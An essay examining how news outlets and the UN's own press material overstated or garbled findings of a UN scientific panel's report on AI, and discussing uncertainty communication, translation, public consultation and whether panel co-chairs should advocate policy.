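Reuters opened its story with the warning that there is no guarantee against catastrophic harm and attributed it to the Panel, although the words were Bengio's. Further down, the story described AI's help with drugs and vaccines and the doubts about its effect on growth. The Jerusalem Post ran Reuters' text under two titles. Browsers and search engines display *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, while the headline on the page itself says, correctly, that AI is outpacing scientific understanding. Somebody had probably combined "scientific understanding"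 and "catastrophic harm" to make a short title. It nearly reverses the Panel's finding about science, since the members credit AI with speeding up research.

Other editors chose different headlines. Allwork.Space ran the same Reuters text under the title *UN panel warns unchecked AI progress could pose catastrophic risks* (2026), while Euronews' *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026) combined control with inequality. Reuters also sent out a second, more balanced story, which opens with AI's "huge potential benefits" and appeared in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

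Smaller changes are harder to notice. The table compares the executive summary with the Reuters stories and with coverage by UN News (*‘The science is here’*), The Indian Express (*Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*) and The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates.

| The Panel's summary | The published version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| One study found that the length of certain software tasks doubles every four to seven months | AI's "task complexity" doubles at that rate (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post) | One measure of programming became a general trend |
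| Agents will soon complete tasks of days or weeks if progress continues at this rate | They "will soon" do so (UN News) | The forecast lost its condition |
| The United States has 75% of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers | It has about 75% of "global AI computing capacity" (The Indian Express) | A list of 500 machines became the whole world |
| Agents may work with little or no human oversight | They may work with little or no "human regulation" (The National) | Supervision of a machine became law |
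| Poor information weakens the shared reality on which trust depends | It weakens trust directly (Reuters, in The Standard) | A quotation lost five words without an ellipsis |

Four of these five changes make the claim broader or more certain than the original, though none is outrageous, and The Indian Express gives the exact figure for computing power later in its article. The National also wrote that the report "urged governments" to cooperate and invest. The Panel says it makes no recommendations, but its members wrote in places that investment was needed, which encouraged the mistake.

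*UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, follows the press release closely. It cuts Ressa's reference to "our species" but marks the cut with an ellipsis. It also leaves out the American and Chinese shares of computing power, but the press release does not contain those figures either, so the omission need not be political.

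The UN's own reporters also introduced errors. In a separate interview, UN News attributed to Ressa three sentences that the press release attributes to António Guterres, including the statement that the cost of waiting is rising. The interview therefore presents a politician's argument as a remark by the co-chair of a scientific panel.

Journalists made some of these errors, but the emphasis on catastrophe came mostly from the UN's press material and the co-chairs. The most effective correction would be for the Panel's members to approve the press release along with the summary. They could require the release to include one well-supported benefit, one well-supported risk and a sentence on what remains unknown.

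An assessment can give equal space to benefits and risks and still not be neutral. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk already involves political assumptions. According to McNeil, the Panel treats the worldwide spread of AI as desirable while warning about the companies that would supply it. The Panel could help answer this objection by explaining how its members chose their topics.

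### Making findings easier to understand and use

An assessment body could publish a one-page summary for the public, written by a professional writer and checked by the experts. Because a false impression can take years to correct, staff should first spend a few days asking a few dozen people from different backgrounds to explain each finding in their own words. If several of them think "no guarantee" means "likely", staff should rewrite the sentence before releasing the summary.

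When experts can defend a probability, they should print the number beside the word for it, such as "likely", as studies of IPCC language suggest. Some experts fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. Nobody can defend a probability for loss of control over AI, so experts should say that and explain why.

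Translation affects who can check a claim. At its launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* was available in full only in English and French, although the executive summary came in all six official UN languages. An Arabic speaker could read the conclusions but not the evidence. Speakers of other languages depended on the press. Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026), a Hungarian version of the Reuters story, mistranslates policymakers' need for robust evidence as a need for a "firm guarantee", and self-improving AI as AI that corrects itself. The Panel could prevent many such mistakes by publishing translations of its 20 or 30 most important terms in many more languages, with a sentence explaining each.

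Local examples help people see why a finding matters to them. The Indian Express connected the concentration of computing power with India's programme to buy computing hardware, which made a global statistic relevant to Indian taxpayers. But a vivid example may not be typical. Panel members from the region could supply examples and say how common each one is.

Public consultation can improve the questions experts study as well as their answers. The Global Dialogue's written submissions reveal little about people who have never heard of the process. A better method is to select ordinary people at random and give them time and expert help. In 2023, a British project called the People's Panel on AI did this with 11 people, who followed public events around the Bletchley summit and then made recommendations. Eleven people cannot represent a country, but they can point out subjects that experts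 have neglected. The experts should then decide what the evidence shows without putting it to a vote.

### Whether authors should also advocate

Bengio and Ressa openly advocate policies outside the Panel. At the launch, an AFP reporter pointed out that describing climate science had not been enough, and asked whether the Panel's refusal to make recommendations would limit it in the same way. Bengio replied that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, and said this was why the UN had separated the Panel from the Global Dialogue. He added that many scientists, including himself and Ressa, take part in policy debates elsewhere.

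On 23 September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that it "faces an unprecedented threat" from uncontrolled AI (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). His website's description of the speech ends with "We must act now." The Panel's brief on OpenAI's agents, published two days before the speech, contains no recommendations. Bengio also speaks for the other assessment, the 2026 Safety Report. Before its launch, he told reporters that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", as Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports.

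Supporters of advocacy say that people who have spent months studying a danger have a duty to warn others about it, and that if they stay silent, companies with products to sell will dominate the debate. They add that scientists are also citizens, and that an open advocate may be easier to judge than one who hides strong opinions behind neutral language. In a survey of more than 70,000 people in 68 countries, published in 2025 by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, about half thought that scientists should advocate specific policies.

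The evidence on credibility is also fairly reassuring. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. Some posts only reported a finding, and others urged action. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. General calls for action thus seem safer than support for a particular, divisive measure. But participants saw only one post by an invented scientist, and a co-chair of a UN body has far more to lose.

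Opponents of advocacy argue that audiences do not separate a person's roles. When Ressa told reporters that journalists should take the findings to the public if governments failed to act, she added that she was not speaking as the Panel's chair. Few viewers of a short clip would hear that qualification. A government that dislikes a finding can then dismiss the whole report as the work of campaigners. The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review of the IPCC noted criticism of IPCC leaders for appearing to advocate climate policies, and recommended guidelines on who could speak for the organisation and how.

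Advocacy may also affect the work itself. An expert who has publicly demanded a policy will find it harder to accept evidence that the policy is unnecessary, and colleagues may hesitate to challenge a famous co-chair. This problem applies equally to experts who advocate slower AI development and those who advocate faster development.

The case against advocacy is much stronger for chairs than for other members. A panel of 40 can include people who campaign for different policies, and readers can weigh their interests if the Panel publishes them. But the co-chairs represent the whole Panel, and journalists treat their words as the Panel's. They should stop advocating particular policies while they hold the post and, when presenting a report, claim only what their colleagues agreed to. The public debate would lose two well-informed voices for a few years. Bengio could still explain to the Security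 Council what happened at OpenAI and what another such attack might do, and leave the call for action to the other 38 members or to Guterres.
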